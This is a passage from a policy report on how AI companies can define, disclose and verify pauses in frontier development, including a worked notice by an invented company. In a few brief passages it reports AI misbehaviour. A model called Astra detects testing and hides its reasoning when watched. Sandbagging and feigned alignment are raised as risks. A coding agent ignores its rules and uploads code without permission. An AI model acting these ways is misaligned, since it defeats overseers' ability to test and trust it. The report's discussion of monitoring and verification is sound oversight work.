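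The AI Futures Project opposes using safety cases to set the pace of AI development at present. Lifland says his group would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is the approach Amodei favours. He thinks deciding which models to block would almost inevitably involve disputed judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He also doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, a company could write a persuasive safety case long before anyone knew whether its central claim was true.

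An inspector can check a cap by counting chip-hours, without settling any question about alignment. However, a cap does not establish whether a particular model is safe to train, and someone still has to decide when to raise it. Lifland thinks governments should be able to block dangerous training despite the disputes, because he considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

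His objection applies much more to pauses over alignment than to pauses over containment. Keeping a model off the internet with a walled-off environment is an engineering problem, and a determined team can test whether it has been solved, so a safety case is a good way to end a pause over such a failure. But whether a more capable model will share its developer's aims is still a scientific question. A company that pauses over alignment should therefore not treat its own safety case as sufficient. It should also keep a minimum duration and publish any disagreement among the reviewers.

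### Extensions, partial restarts and changed conditions

When a company extends a pause, it should announce the extension before the original end date, name the condition it has not met and give a new date. An extension is usually cautious, but it can also disguise an ordinary delay, such as a late delivery of chips. An evaluator should check whether the company could have resumed development on time if it had met the condition.

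A company can easily describe a partial restart misleadingly. When Anthropic reported in August that most of its RL training had resumed, readers could not tell how much work was still paused. A company could give each paused activity a neutral label when the pause begins, then publish when each one resumed and which condition it had met. For hundreds of similar environments, a count such as "180 of 220 restarted" would be enough. If the 40 still paused had used most of the computing power, the company should say so, because the count alone would make the restart look nearly complete.

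Companies may also have good reasons to change a condition, such as discovering that a test is faulty or that a model can cheat on it. A company can apply a stricter condition immediately. But if it makes a condition easier to meet during a pause, outsiders will reasonably suspect that it could not meet the original one. The company should keep the old wording online beside the new, explain the change and have an evaluator report whether the models or safeguards would have met the old condition. Unless the old test was clearly broken, the easier version should apply only to the next pause.

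## Defining the paused activity and detecting displaced work

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks". Anthropic's own post described a narrower pause, in its higher-risk RL environments. Anyone who relied on Nolan's summary would have counted any training of an unreleased model as a breach, although Anthropic had never claimed to have stopped all of it.

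An inspector can check a company's claim that it paused training only if the pause is defined clearly enough to classify every job in the company's logs as forbidden or permitted. The table compares five ways to define the paused activity, with invented examples.

| Definition by | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Training stage** | "No pretraining before January" | RL training, experiments and data preparation |
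| **Size of run** | "No run above 10^25 operations" | Smaller runs, including experiments that lead to better methods |
| **Named model** | "No further training of Model X" | A sister model built from the same weights under another name |
| **Use of tools** | "No model may run code or browse the web" | Pretraining and other work that needs no tools |
| **Share of computing power** | "At most 30% of our chips for research and training" | Better algorithms, and growth in the number of chips |

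The most familiar way to describe a pause is by the training stage it covers, but the stages have no clear boundaries. A company can train an existing model on large amounts of new text, which developers often call mid-training, and truthfully say that it has started no pretraining run.

A limit on the size of training runs avoids disputes over what a run is called, but a company could stop a run just below the limit and start another from the resulting weights. The limit should therefore apply to the total number of operations in all runs that build on the same weights. Small experiments would still fall below it. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose limits the size of training runs and uses separate legal prohibitions to stop dangerous research.

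OpenAI's measures of summer 2026 show how definitions of a pause can get mixed up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a note by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes them as a pause in RL training, which is a training stage, and a pause in work on Astra, which is a model. OpenAI was also planning future versions of Astra. A pause defined by a model's name should cover that model's descendants, meaning any model that starts from its weights or learns from its outputs.

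OpenAI's September pause covered "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use". The phrase "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applied to all three, pretraining could have continued, because a model needs no tools to predict text. When OpenAI announced the restart, it mentioned RL training and internal inference but not pretraining. This is consistent with a pause that excluded pretraining, but doesn't confirm it.

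The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests defining the paused activity by share of computing power. Its first option is a compulsory temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including internal ones, and one way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on inference. But a company also runs inference during RL training and when AI agents do research, so the rule would have to count only inference for outside customers.

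Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting models' measured performance instead of the work developers do. Under his plan, described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, developers would agree not to cross common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He did not say where the first limit should be. A limit on perplexity would cover any method that improved text prediction, including ones nobody had thought to list. But a company could stay within it while RL training made its model much better at hacking, so the "other measurements" would be very important.

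For a pause like Anthropic's November delay, a combined definition would work best. For example, the company could promise not to use more than 10^24 operations to train any model to predict text, counting every run that builds on the same weights. An inspector could apply that rule to a job log without asking what the company calls each run. But the rule would cover only the work that stopped. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, and a company can keep to any of these definitions without slowing down at all.

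### Where the freed computing power goes

A hypothetical company uses 100 units of computing power a week: 40 for pretraining, 20 for RL training, 10 for research experiments, 5 for safety and security, and 25 for serving customers. The first three make its models more capable, so it uses 70 units a week for capability work. It then pauses pretraining for six weeks, which frees 240 units. The table shows the six-week totals if the company leaves the freed chips idle, moves them to safety and security, or moves them to RL training.

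| | No pause | Chips idle | Moved to safety | Moved to RL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining** | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **RL training** | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 |
| **Research experiments** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **All capability work** | **420** | **180** | **180** | **420** |
| **Safety and security** | 30 | 30 | 270 | 30 |
| **Customers** | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| **Idle** | 0 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

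The company could truthfully announce in all three cases that it had done no pretraining for six weeks. Its capability work would fall by 57% if the chips stood idle or went to safety, and by nothing if they went to RL training. A simple ratio captures the difference:

displacement = increase in other capability work / decrease in the paused activity

It is 0 in the idle and safety cases and 240/240 = 1 in the RL case. If the company split the freed units equally between safety and RL training, it would be 0.5.

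The ratio is accurate only if a unit of RL training improves a model as much as a unit of pretraining, which is probably not the case. If RL training were half as productive, moving all 240 units would make up for only half of the lost progress. A company might also be unable to make good use of three times its normal RL computing power, for instance if it could not vet new RL environments fast enough, which was Anthropic's problem in April. An evaluator therefore needs the figures for each kind of work as well as the total.

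The company can also catch up after the pause. Suppose the delayed run needs 480 units, which would take 12 weeks at 40 units a week. If the company starts six weeks late but uses 60 units a week, the run takes eight weeks and finishes only two weeks behind schedule. Records that ended with the pause would not show the faster work.

Staff can also move to other work, which may hardly appear in records of computing use. If 50 pretraining researchers spent the six weeks improving the data and code for the delayed run, the job logs would show little activity, but the model that started training in January might then be better than the one planned for November. Product releases aren't a reliable sign of displacement either, because a company can release a model weeks after it has finished training it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complained that Anthropic kept releasing products, including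 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but those launches don't show that capability work continued during the pause.

Some proposals also specify where the freed resources should go. In a proposal for the Institute for Progress, Fist and colleagues would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Under that approach, the RL case in the table would fail even though the company had stopped pretraining.

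### Choosing the baseline and reporting the figures

The company's activity in the weeks before the pause is a suitable baseline for a run that the company interrupts, but not for one that it postpones. If the company in the example had finished its last pretraining run in September and planned to start the next in November, its October records would show no pretraining. Postponing the new run would free no computing power compared with October, although it would free 240 units compared with the plan.

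Using past use as the baseline can also make an honest company appear to have displaced work. Suppose new chips raise its capacity to 120 units a week, and it had always planned to use 15 of the extra 20 for RL training. Over six weeks, RL training would grow by 90 units. An evaluator who compared this with October would mistake the growth for displaced work unless they also checked the plan.

The company should therefore use the last plan it made before it considered pausing, ideally fixed by a cryptographic commitment. It should also disclose its past use to the evaluator, who can then check whether the plan was inflated.

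The public doesn't need all of these figures. How a company divides its computing power between methods is commercially sensitive, but capability work as a share of the baseline shows most of the slowdown. That share is 43% in the idle and safety cases and 100% in the RL case.

| Figure | For the public | For an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | The date on which the company fixed it | The full schedule and weekly allocations, with past use |
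| **Total capacity** | Whether it grew during the pause | Chip-hours a week, including rented chips |
| **Paused activity** | Amount remaining, which may be zero | Every job that might fall under the definition |
| **All capability work** | Percentage of the baseline, as a range | Chip-hours for each kind of work |
| **Safety and security work** | Whether it grew, and roughly by how much | List of projects and what they produced |
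| **Staff** | Number moved and the general area they moved to | Teams before, during and after the pause |
| **Catching up** | The same percentage for an equal period afterwards | The delayed run's actual speed and planned speed |

Even the single percentage reveals part of the company's plan. If capability work falls to 43% of the planned amount and nothing else has changed, a rival can work out that pretraining was due to take the other 57%. Reporting "below 50%" would hide the exact share while still showing a large slowdown.

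The percentage also depends on what the company counts as safety work. If it labelled 100 units of RL training as safety work, its reported capability work would drop from 420 units to 320. Anthropic's waiting period for new models has the same problem.

### Anthropic's 14-day waiting period

A waiting period restricts how a company uses a model after training it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to advance the development of upcoming models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The restriction is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, according to Tech Trenches. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*,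 Amodei said that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

Amodei wants the law to set a period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially, according to the passage that Lifland quotes. Neither this legal rule, which would apply only to significantly more capable models, nor Anthropic's own rule would stop a company from using older models to help train the next one.

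The delay added by a 14-day rule depends on how long researchers used to wait for new models. The rule adds four days if they normally waited ten while colleagues tested a model, and nothing if they normally waited three weeks. Anthropic would need to publish its usual interval for outsiders to know what the rule changed. CNA also reported that Anthropic had delayed the "full" internal deployment of one frontier model, which leaves open whether some employees were already using it.

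A company could avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a gain of five points on some test counts as significant, and each new version gains three. No version would have to wait if the company compared it only with the one before. If the company instead compared each version with the last model that had completed a waiting period, the second version would be six points ahead and would have to wait. The rule should also cover checkpoints, because a copy saved a week before training ends may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

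The exemption for security work is harder to police. For example, a new model might find a fault in the software that runs RL training, and repairing it might close a security hole and also make training 5% faster. The security team could reasonably call the repair exempt, and a critic could just as reasonably call it capability research.

Tech Trenches objects mainly that, for now, Anthropic decides which work the pause covers. Its author runs coding agents under a file of written rules, and one agent ignored a rule written in capitals and twice uploaded code without permission. The author concludes that written rules work only as requests and that binding limits have to be enforced in software. Anthropic could likewise block its researchers' access to a new model by default and allow it only for approved projects.

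A member of the safety staff who does not work on building models could approve those projects. An embedded evaluator could review the approvals afterwards and publish any disagreement. Making the evaluator approve everything in advance would be stricter, but it could hold up urgent security repairs. For the review to work, the log would have to record the following for each use of the new model:

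- the model or checkpoint, and the time
- the team and project
- the exemption it claimed and the person who approved it
- the chip-hours it used
- where the output went, such as a code repository or a dataset

The last entry would be the most useful because an evaluator could follow the output. If code from a "security" project appeared in the next model's training software on day eight, the evaluator would ask why. If work served both purposes, the company could keep its results out of the next model until the waiting period ended, unless they fixed a serious weakness.

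An evaluator should also compare the amount of exempt work with what safety teams did before. If they used the previous model for 1,000 chip-hours a day, and exempt use of the new model reached 6,000, some of it might be ordinary research labeled as exempt. The increase could have a legitimate explanation, such as a large security review, but the company should have to give it.

### How much time these measures buy

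The AI Futures Project has estimated how long these measures would delay the arrival of very capable AI. According to Lifland, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the pretraining delay. For waiting periods, the group estimated the effect on two milestones, an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

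| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has a small estimated effect largely because the company can still improve its algorithms and continue RL training while one run is on hold. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

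The estimate for the 14-day waiting period assumes that the rule stays in place throughout takeoff, the period when AI increasingly speeds up its own development. The wait would therefore apply to each new model, whereas the six-week pretraining delay happens once, so the estimates don't show that two weeks of waiting are better than six weeks without pretraining. Anthropic has adopted the waiting period only as an experiment. If it dropped the rule after one model, the effect would presumably be much smaller.

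Lifland calls the assumptions behind the estimates for the longer period generous. The delay would shrink if companies could exempt small improvements or relabel research as safety work. Both figures are also medians of wide distributions.

When Amodei described six weeks as very substantial, he was comparing the delay with the narrow gaps between competing developers, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. His description is compatible with the figure of two or three days, because a six-week delay can erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor and still hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could also achieve its stated purpose of protecting the weights better, regardless of its effect on that date. But if Anthropic presented it as a slowdown in AI progress, readers would need to know how much other capability work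 had continued.

### Caps on computing power for AI research

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on all the computing power a company spends on AI research and development. In the example, a cap of 30 units a week on capability work would allow 180 units over six weeks. The company could divide them between pretraining, RL training and experiments as it liked, but moving its 40 pretraining units to RL training would break the cap.

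An inspector can check whether a company stayed under a cap without working out what it would have done otherwise. What it would have done still matters for judging whether the cap has any effect. If the company had planned to use 70 units, a cap of 80 would not restrict it.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on total research computing power, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on each training run to guard against evasion. The hard cap is for risks that could arise suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually. The essay argues for this approach over an absolute pause because nobody can time a pause precisely. If a government paused too early, the pause would happen when safety work could achieve least. With a cap, the government could raise the limit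 faster or more slowly as it learned more.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some theoretical support for expecting caps to work. In its model, if computing power for training and experiments grows half as fast, so does AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. But the paper acknowledges that one of its main assumptions, that there will be no software-only singularity, is contestable. In such a singularity, AI would keep accelerating by improving its own algorithms without more chips. A slowdown would be most urgent in that situation, but a cap might work much less well.

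Critics also expect companies to cheat. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It also notes that Amodei conceded in his September essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable". The article cites the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Inspectors inside the company would see far more than a satellite could, but they would still have to decide, for instance, whether a subsidiary that bought access to the company's model and ran experiments on it counted as a customer.

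If the cap includes safety research, a company under pressure may cut that work first, but if the cap exempts it, the company can relabel capability work as safety. A second, higher cap on all research would limit what the company could gain from false labels. With weekly caps of 30 units on capability work and 60 on all research, it could do at most 30 extra units of capability work a week by labeling it as safety.

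A cap would slow harmless research along with dangerous research. Amodei's approach of blocking particular models is meant to avoid this. A cap would also fail one of Fist and colleagues' tests for good policy, which is to target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. However, Amodei's approach depends on disputed judgements of risk, which a cap does not require.

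A national cap could also reduce the United States' lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at about six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones. It concludes that limits on computing power would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power falls back less than one might expect. This also weakens the case for a mild cap, which would not slow a company much.

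Most of these objections concern a permanent rule for a whole industry. A company that wants to make a six-week pause credible could temporarily cap its own capability work. In the example, a cap of 30 units a week would prevent the company from moving to RL training, which a promise to stop pretraining would allow.

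## A worked disclosure notice for a limited pause

The notice below combines a cap on capability work with the dates, tests and checks that most of the 2026 announcements lacked. The notice was invented for this report, as were Northmere, the company that publishes it, and Calder, the evaluator that checks it. Northmere has 100,000 chips and was about to start a large pretraining run when a test suggested that its newest model, Model J, might be dangerously good at hacking.

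### How chemical weapons inspectors protect trade secrets

Several of the notice's rules come from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Like AI companies, chemical companies have processes to hide from rivals, but inspectors still have to find out whether a plant is making anything the treaty bans.

Routine verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention begins with declarations. At least 60 days before each year begins, each country must declare what its plants expect to do with one group of dangerous chemicals. It must declare any activity planned after that at least five days before the work starts, and within 90 days after the year ends it must report what the plants actually did. The US Bureau of Industry and Security lists amendments for changed plans among the filings the treaty requires of industry. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) tells plant operators that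 inspectors come mainly to verify that the declaration is accurate. Because the plant has already declared its plans, it cannot choose a convenient baseline once the inspectors arrive.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected country then provides "managed access" by negotiating with the inspectors how much they see of each place. The country may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and most of the methods for doing so have an equivalent in an AI company.

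| At a chemical site | At an AI company |
|---|---|
| Cover sensitive equipment | Hide the settings that reveal a model's architecture |
| Analyse samples only for the presence of listed chemicals | Run a query on the job logs that returns only whether any job exceeded the limit |
| Let inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter | Let evaluators choose chip-hours at random and examine the jobs behind them |
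| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors | Show the most sensitive records to one evaluator |
| Record vehicles leaving the site before inspectors get inside | Stop deleting logs, and record large transfers between data centres, from the first day |

A country that uses these protections to refuse full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* likewise lets countries protect whatever information they think necessary, provided they still demonstrate compliance. An AI company that hid a job's settings could meet such a duty by having an engineer demonstrate what the job did.

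Inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office, and the inspected country receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The country can ask for changes that keep confidential material inside the treaty organization, but the organization's staff decide whether to make them. Anthropic has more power under its terms with METR, because it can require METR to cut material in certain categories, and METR can only object in public. Inspectors must also assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received, and whether it was enough to do their job.

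Challenge inspections are a weaker precedent than routine ones. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called a possible request after the 2018 attack on Douma "uncharted territory". The treaty also bars citizens of the inspected country and of the country that requested the inspection from the inspection team, while AI companies choose their own evaluators. A company can still copy the methods these inspections use to protect secrets.

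### The public notice

> **Northmere: notice of a limited pause, 25 February 2027**
>
> **Trigger and evidence.** On 22 February, Model J passed 44 of 120 tasks in our test of finding and exploiting unknown software flaws (95% interval: 29% to 46%). We treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole interval is below 40%. The model had ten attempts per task and standard hacking tools, and we had removed its training to refuse. We test every new model on dates we publish in advance, and announce within three working days whether it crossed the threshold.
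>
> **Paused activity.** We will not start Run K, our next pretraining run. During the pause we will also not use more than 10^24 operations to train any model to predict text, counting together all runs that build on the same weights.
>
> **Exemptions.** We will continue to serve customers, do safety and security work, train existing models with reinforcement learning and run experiments. All work that makes our models more capable will together use less than half of the computing power we had planned for it each week.
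>
> **Baseline.** Our schedule of 1 February had Run K starting on 1 March. We published a code for that schedule the same day.
>
> **Start.** The pause begins today. The weekly limit on computing power applies from 1 March.
>
> **Review dates.** We will publish progress reports on 24 March and 21 April, even if nothing has changed.
>
> **Resumption condition.** Run K will not start before 26 April. Before then, our monitoring must catch all of 300 planted escape attempts. An outside security team must also spend 400 hours trying to copy a dummy weights file out of the training cluster, and fail. If we need longer, we will announce a new date.
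>
> **Who decides.** Our chief executive decides when to restart, but only after Calder confirms in writing that we have met the condition. We can extend the pause without Calder's agreement. We will not end it early because of anything a competitor does.
>
> **Who checks.** Calder takes no money from us and owns no shares in us. Three of its staff have access to our schedules, job logs and employees. Calder can publish its conclusions without our approval. We can require cuts only to protect weights, training data, model design and unrepaired flaws, and Calder can object to them in public. If Calder leaves or loses access, we will announce it within two days.
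>
> **Changes and breaches.** We will publish any weaker term five days before it takes effect, beside the old wording. A stricter term can apply at once. We will tell Calder about a breach within 24 hours. Whoever finds it, the public will hear of it within 72 hours.
>
> **Closing report.** We will announce the restart on the day it happens. Calder will publish a preliminary finding within 72 hours, and we will publish a full report within 20 days, including Calder's assessment of its access. A supplement will cover the eight weeks after the restart.
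>
> *Signed by the chief executive of Northmere*

The 44 passes amount to 37%, which is below the 40% threshold, but the interval includes 40%, so the rule requires a pause. If Northmere feared that publishing the score would attract thieves, it could give the score to Calder and publish only that the interval reached 40%.

Northmere gives the size of its exemptions because an exemption without a stated size can undo much of a pause. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Amodei acknowledged, in a note to his November essay, that smaller research would make up for some of Anthropic's delay, though by no means all. Readers had no figure for how much. A single number also cannot fully describe staff moves that are still under way. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical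 employees, mainly from RL training, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. Northmere's progress reports would give the number who had moved by each date.

The sentence about competitors rules out an exception that some companies keep. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. A company may have good reasons to want such an exception, but it should disclose the exception in the notice. Otherwise, readers may count on a pause that the company believes it may abandon.

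Northmere also promises to announce Calder's departure because an evaluator could otherwise leave without anyone noticing. A commenter on METR's report on four companies pointed to a footnote acknowledging that companies could leave the process silently at any time. METR wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

Coordinated pauses could violate antitrust law, as Alaga and Schuett warned. Northmere's notice would reach every developer and the public at the same time, without private talks between competitors. Lawyers would still need to check the notice if several companies planned to pause together.

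### What each reader receives

The table shows what Northmere withholds from the public notice. Calder views the material in the second column on Northmere's computers without taking copies, and a regulator with the power to ask for it would do the same. For the items in the third column, the public receives only short codes that can be used to check whether the content has changed.

| Field | Evaluator or regulator only | Sealed by a commitment | Why no weights or training data come out |
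|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger and evidence** | Tasks, solutions and the model's attempts | Tasks and scoring rules, from 1 February | A score and a record of attempts contain neither |
| **Paused activity** | Every job that might fall under the definition | Job logs, every day | Logs give a job's size and duration, not its contents |
| **Exemptions** | Weekly chip-hours for each kind of work, and the exact caps | Planned allocations, from 1 February | These are amounts of computing power |
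| **Baseline** | Full schedule, its edit history and chip reservations | Schedule, from 1 February | The schedule refers to datasets by label |
| **Start** | The order to stop, and confirmation that staff received it | Job log for 25 February | The public receives only a date |
| **Review dates** | Unexplained chip-hours, staff moves and refused requests | Job logs up to each review | The public receives only totals and ranges |
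| **Resumption condition** | Results of the 300 attempts, the security team's methods and any weakness it found | The attempts, which Calder writes and seals | The team tries to steal a dummy file, so even a successful theft would reveal nothing |
| **Who decides** | Minutes of the decision | Nothing | The public receives only a job title |
| **Who checks** | Names of the employees Calder interviewed | Calder's own list of days and data centres to examine | Calder takes away notes, not files |
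| **Changes and breaches** | Cause of a breach, including any unrepaired flaw | Every version of the notice | The wording contains neither |
| **Closing report** | Scores of the best internal model before and after, and Run K's actual speed | The full evidence file | The public part contains conclusions, counts and ranges |

Calder seals its list of days and data centres so that it can later prove it did not remove any inconvenient entries. Northmere doesn't see the list in advance.

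Northmere's exact caps are confidential. It had planned to use 70% of its computing power for capability work: 40% for Run K, 20% for RL training and 10% for experiments. During the pause it may use 30% for capability work. A second cap of 60% covers capability and safety work together, to limit how much capability work could be relabelled as safety work.

The arrangement works only if Calder is competent and can keep secrets. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic sets for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when a test has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned. METR has its security tested at least once a year and escalates any security alert left unresolved for 12 hours. Northmere could require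 the same of Calder.

### Five ways the pause could fail

Calder examines the previous week's records every Monday. The longest delays in the table follow from this schedule and the 72-hour rule, assuming that the records are complete and Calder recognizes what it sees.

| Failure | What reveals it | When Calder learns | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run K starts early** | Job logs, compared with total chip capacity | Within a week | Within ten days |
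| **Computing power moves to other capability work** | Weekly chip-hours for each kind of work | Within a week | Within ten days |
| **Northmere quietly rewrites the condition** | Saved copies and codes of the notice | The same day | The same day, if anyone compares the versions |
| **Northmere does not declare a crossed trigger** | Test calendar and raw results | Within a day of the test | Three working days after the test, when the result is due |
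| **Run K starts before Northmere meets the standard** | No written confirmation from Calder | The same day if announced, otherwise within a week | The same day if announced, otherwise within ten days |

#### The run starts early

Each week Calder picks 20 chip-hours at random and examines the jobs that ran in them. If Run K had secretly started as planned, it would be using 40% of the chips, and the chance that all 20 picks missed it would be 0.6^20, or less than one in 25,000. If it used only 4% of the chips, a week's picks would miss it 44% of the time (0.96^20), but the picks for all eight weeks would miss it only about 0.15% of the time (0.96^160).

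Smaller runs are harder to catch. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run just over the limit of 10^24 operations would use about 0.5% of the available chip time over eight weeks. The chance that all 160 picks would miss it is about 44%. Calder should therefore examine every large job as well, so that Northmere could hide such a run only by splitting it into many small jobs with false labels.

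Northmere could also leave a job out of its logs. Over eight weeks its chips provide 134.4 million chip-hours, and 0.5% of that is enough for 9.7 × 10^23 operations, just below the limit. Calder can rule out a forbidden run only if Northmere accounts for at least 99.5% of its chip time, which would be very demanding. If 3.8% were missing, as in the earlier example of a company with 100,000 chips, the gap could hide enough computation for about 6% of Run K. Calder should therefore publish the size of the gap, not only confirm the pause. Calder could still miss a run on rented chips that appeared in neither Northmere's accounts nor its suppliers' records.

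#### Computing power moves to other work

If Northmere raised RL training from 20% of its computing power to 45% and kept its experiments unchanged, its capability work would reach 55%, above the 30% cap, and the weekly figures would show the breach. If it rushed Run K after the restart to catch up, the public would learn this from the supplement eight weeks later.

Calder would find it harder to notice if Northmere were getting more out of the same chips. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thought more efficient use of computing power accounted for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. A team could find such improvements through small experiments during the pause while staying under every cap.

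This is why Calder compares the scores of Northmere's best internal model before and after the pause. The comparison needs a broad set of tests because, as Zvi points out, perplexity measures only pretraining. Even a broad set would not reveal improvements that Northmere had prepared for Run K but not yet used.

#### Northmere rewrites the condition

Suppose Northmere changed "all of 300 planted escape attempts" to "nearly all". Anyone with a saved copy could see the change and use the published code to prove which version was the original. Readers would not have to search a version history to find the change, as they did when Anthropic dropped its promise about the fourth AI Safety Level.

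Northmere could make the test easier without changing the wording. It might plant clumsy escape attempts that any monitoring would catch, or tune its monitoring to the attempts in the test. To prevent both, Calder writes the attempts and seals them. The 400 hours of attempted theft are easier to weaken, since Northmere could hire an inexperienced team. Calder should have to approve the team, and its report should describe the members' experience.

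#### A crossed trigger goes undeclared

This failure would normally leave no pause notice to examine. Outsiders need the test calendar, which Northmere publishes in advance, because a late or missing result is a warning. Calder receives the raw results within a day and can calculate the interval without Northmere's help. Calder's right to publish matters here, as METR's did when Ajeya Cotra said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed a threshold.

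A model that does badly on purpose could defeat these checks. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time when it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If Northmere's next model passed only 20 tasks and showed similar signs, a "not crossed" result would be weak evidence. Calder should publish any such signs with the result.

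Northmere could also leave a model untested by treating it as an experiment rather than a "new model". Calder would see from the job logs that the model existed, but would have to recognize that it was capable enough to need a test.

#### Run K starts before the standard is met

If Northmere announced the restart without Calder's confirmation, readers would immediately see that the confirmation was missing. If it restarted in secret, the job logs would reveal the run, just as they would reveal an early start. The law could add another check. Mynavi News reported that Amodei wants companies to be required to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model. Under such a rule, a regulator could ask for Northmere's assessment and compare its date with that of Calder's confirmation.

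Calder might also confirm the result too readily because it wants to keep its access. Its published account of what it was shown and what it was refused would help readers spot this, but not if Calder had full access and judged badly. Northmere could meet the standard honestly and still be unsafe, since a government could put far more effort into stealing the weights than a skilled team can in 400 hours.

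### A version that a company could publish this week

Many companies have no evaluator like Calder and no sealed schedule from before their decision. They could still publish this:

> On 25 February we postponed our next pretraining run, Run K, from 1 March to 26 April at the earliest. Our hacking test could not show that Model J was below our threshold. Reinforcement learning, experiments, safety work and customer services continue, and we have set no limit on them. Run K will start only after our monitoring has caught all 300 planted escape attempts. Our chief executive decides whether we have met that condition. No outsider has checked this statement. We will publish a progress report on 24 March, any change or breach within 72 hours, and the restart on the day it happens. The SHA-256 hash of our current training schedule is [64 characters].

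The company already has this information, and the statement contains no weights or training data. Free software can calculate the code in seconds. The company would only need to add a random number to the schedule first, then keep the number and the schedule safe.

Even this short version would have improved on some 2026 announcements. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A dated statement in February would have let people ask about the delay while it was happening and compare the outcome with what the company had promised.

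The short version loses most of the protection against the five failures. Outsiders could still detect a rewritten condition by comparing copies. They would learn of an early start, a premature restart or an undeclared trigger only if an employee reported it or the company admitted it. Moving all of Run K's chips to RL training would not count as a breach, because the statement sets no limit on other work.

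The baseline is also weaker, because the company could have written the March start date on the morning it published the code. If it now starts publishing a code for its schedule each month and one for its job logs each day, an evaluator who arrives in the summer can still check whether the company kept to the pause, and the baseline for its next pause will be fixed in advance.
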